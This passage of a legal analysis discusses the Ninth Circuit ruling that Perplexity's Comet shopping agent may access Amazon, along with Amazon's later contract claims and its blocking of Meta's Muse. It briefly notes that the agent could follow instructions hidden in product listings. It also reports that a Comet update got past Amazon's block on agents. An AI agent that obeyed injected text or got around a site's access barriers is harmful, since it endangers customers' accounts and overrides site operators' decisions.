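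The entries for cloud agents are predictions, because the panel ruled only on Comet. A provider could argue that it merely rents its customer a browser. *Cablevision*, a copyright case that the law professor Eric Goldman mentions in comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, would help that argument. A cable company recorded programmes on its own equipment when subscribers pressed a button, and the court held that the subscribers had made the copies. But that decision came from a different appeals court and concerned a different law, and Power lost even though it had acted at its users' request. A cloud provider that ignored a cease-and-desist letter would be taking a serious risk.

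The distinction makes little practical difference to Amazon or its customers, because in both arrangements the AI company sees pages from a private account and chooses what to click, and a mistaken order costs the same to correct. The panel's approach is easier to defend as a reading of the statute, which is about entering computers and does not cover every way of harming a business that runs them.

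The ruling also gives developers a reason to move agents onto their customers' machines. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that developers avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. Websites would then have the most trouble identifying the agents that are best protected from CFAA liability.

The panel left open whether a company could control its agent so closely that the company would be accessing the site, even if the agent ran locally. For example, a customer might tell a local agent to keep the kitchen stocked for a year. The provider's software would then decide when to open Amazon, what had run out and which brand to order, perhaps while the customer slept. It would be harder to say in that case that the customer was accessing Amazon's site with the agent's help.

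### Amazon's case

Amazon says companies that offer to buy things for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision "whether or not to participate". It points out that food delivery apps work this way with restaurants, and travel agencies with airlines.

The comparison makes a stronger case for agents identifying themselves than for requiring Amazon's consent. An airline that knows it is dealing with an agency can set terms for changes and refunds, and knows whom to call when a booking goes wrong. If a hidden agent orders the wrong kettle, Amazon must handle the return without knowing what caused the mistake. But a delivery app takes orders through its own service, while Comet works in the customer's existing Amazon account. In that respect, Comet is more like a friend using the customer's laptop at the customer's request.

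Amazon argues that letting an outside company's software operate inside customers' accounts is a security risk. Perplexity replied that login details stay on the customer's device, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2025). That helps protect the password, but Perplexity still receives screenshots, which can show a customer's address and past orders. The Assistant could also follow instructions hidden in a product listing. Amazon called the tool "uniquely reckless" in its later request for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*.

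Amazon also says Comet gives customers a worse shopping experience because it may miss the best price. According to Cooley, the panel found the evidence about prices and products weak and abstract, and the security concerns unconvincing. Courts grant preliminary injunctions only if waiting for a trial would cause harm that money can't repair, and a customer who overpays for an item can usually return it. A documented theft from an account would have been much stronger evidence.

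### The case for the customer's choice of tools

Perplexity said Amazon "does not believe in your right to hire labor", according to Customer Experience Dive. On this view, a person who is allowed to shop on Amazon should also be allowed to choose who or what helps them. The argument is especially strong for a customer whose disability makes the site hard to use.

Amazon's interests may differ from its customers'. Amazon sells advertising and sponsored places in its search results, which are less effective when the shopper is an agent that buys one item and leaves. Amazon also has its own shopping agents. According to Insurance Journal (2025), "Buy For Me" lets people shop from other brands within Amazon's app, while the assistant Rufus recommends products and manages baskets. Amazon's commercial motive is a reason to examine its security concerns carefully, though it doesn't make them false.

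Perplexity's supporters were mainly concerned about the CFAA. Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). EFF says developers often ask it about the law, even when their tools only give other people a new way to use a website. In their *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group, warned that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who use automated tools. For example, a shop could threaten them with prosecution over an anonymous price check. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

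The panel also said an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

The ruling may have moved some legal risk to customers, because they now count as the ones accessing the site. Techdirt points out that a company can frighten people with a demand letter without suing, though that would risk a public backlash. The criminal risk to an ordinary customer looks small. After *Van Buren*, a person with an open account is entitled to enter it, and using a forbidden tool there looks more like a breach of contract than hacking. The risk would be greater for a customer who got back in under another name after Amazon closed their account.

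Goldman sees no easy answer. If courts enforce every restriction in a website's terms, people may face lawsuits over everyday browsing. But Amazon made its wishes clear, and website operators need some legal power to keep out attackers. Goldman expects them to claim more of that power than they need.

### Back in the district court

On 18 August Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the appeal before a larger group of judges. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case continued in the district court.

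Amazon filed an amended complaint there on 21 September. It now relies on contract law more than hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon also accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers did. Because the panel limited its ruling to the facts before it, Amazon may be able to revive its CFAA claim if it proves that the servers did more than the panel believed.

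The outcome of *hiQ* shows why a contract claim is worth bringing. hiQ won the appeal on the CFAA, but the district court later found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. Ropes & Gray reports that the final judgment awarded LinkedIn $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

Amazon can sue Perplexity for breach of contract only if Perplexity itself accepted Amazon's terms, for example by opening an account. Otherwise, Amazon could claim tortious interference, which means knowingly causing somebody else to break a contract. This claim would fit the Ninth Circuit's ruling well, because Amazon could accept that its customers are the ones who access the site and argue that Perplexity helps them breach their agreements. The cease-and-desist letter would be evidence that Perplexity acted knowingly. Amazon would still have to prove harm, and some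 of its losses, such as those from advertisements that customers never saw, are hard to value.

Trespass to chattels, or interfering with someone's property, is a less promising claim. California's Supreme Court held in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) that unwanted messages to a computer system are not trespass unless they damage the system or impair how it works. Agents are still such a small share of web traffic that Amazon would probably struggle to show that Comet slows its servers.

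Amazon could also invoke the DMCA's ban on circumventing technical access controls. Ticketmaster used it in 2007 against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy in bulk. The court found that RMG had probably violated it by getting around Ticketmaster's CAPTCHA, which protected copyrighted web pages. Amazon might make the same argument about the August 2025 update that got Comet past Amazon's barrier. Perplexity could reply that the barrier existed to keep agents out of accounts, not to protect product descriptions from copying.

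Goldman wonders how the RMG case fits with the new ruling. Ticket brokers operated RMG's software, much as customers operate Comet, yet the court held RMG responsible. The difference may be that RMG did more to help its users, such as passing purchase requests through many network addresses to avoid blocks. Goldman expects courts to look closely at that kind of help, which could lead to expensive lawsuits with inconsistent results.

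### What the marketplaces' terms forbid

The panel said its decision "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through its terms with users. When Amazon sued, it relied on a clause that bans "data mining, robots, or similar data gathering and extraction tools". The clause clearly covers a program that copies thousands of prices, but less clearly covers an agent that buys a single kettle, since buying is not data gathering.

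eBay's wording is more explicit. An update to its user agreement, in force since February 2026, bans buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models and any automated process that tries to place orders without human review, unless eBay has given permission. An agent that fills a basket and leaves the final click to the customer might escape the last part, but eBay also bans robots and other automated tools in general.

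Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon from the shopping agent Muse, and Meta declined. From the evening of 20 September, Amazon used a pop-up to tell people who sent Muse to its store that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon says that Meta never told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that Muse appears to store customers' login details. According to Constantin, Meta says Muse keeps what users share in secure storage and can use passwords without seeing them.

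Amazon's pop-up stops the agent and makes it harder for a customer who tries again to claim ignorance of the rule. Amazon can then suspend the account without going to court, though it would lose that customer's business. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents too.
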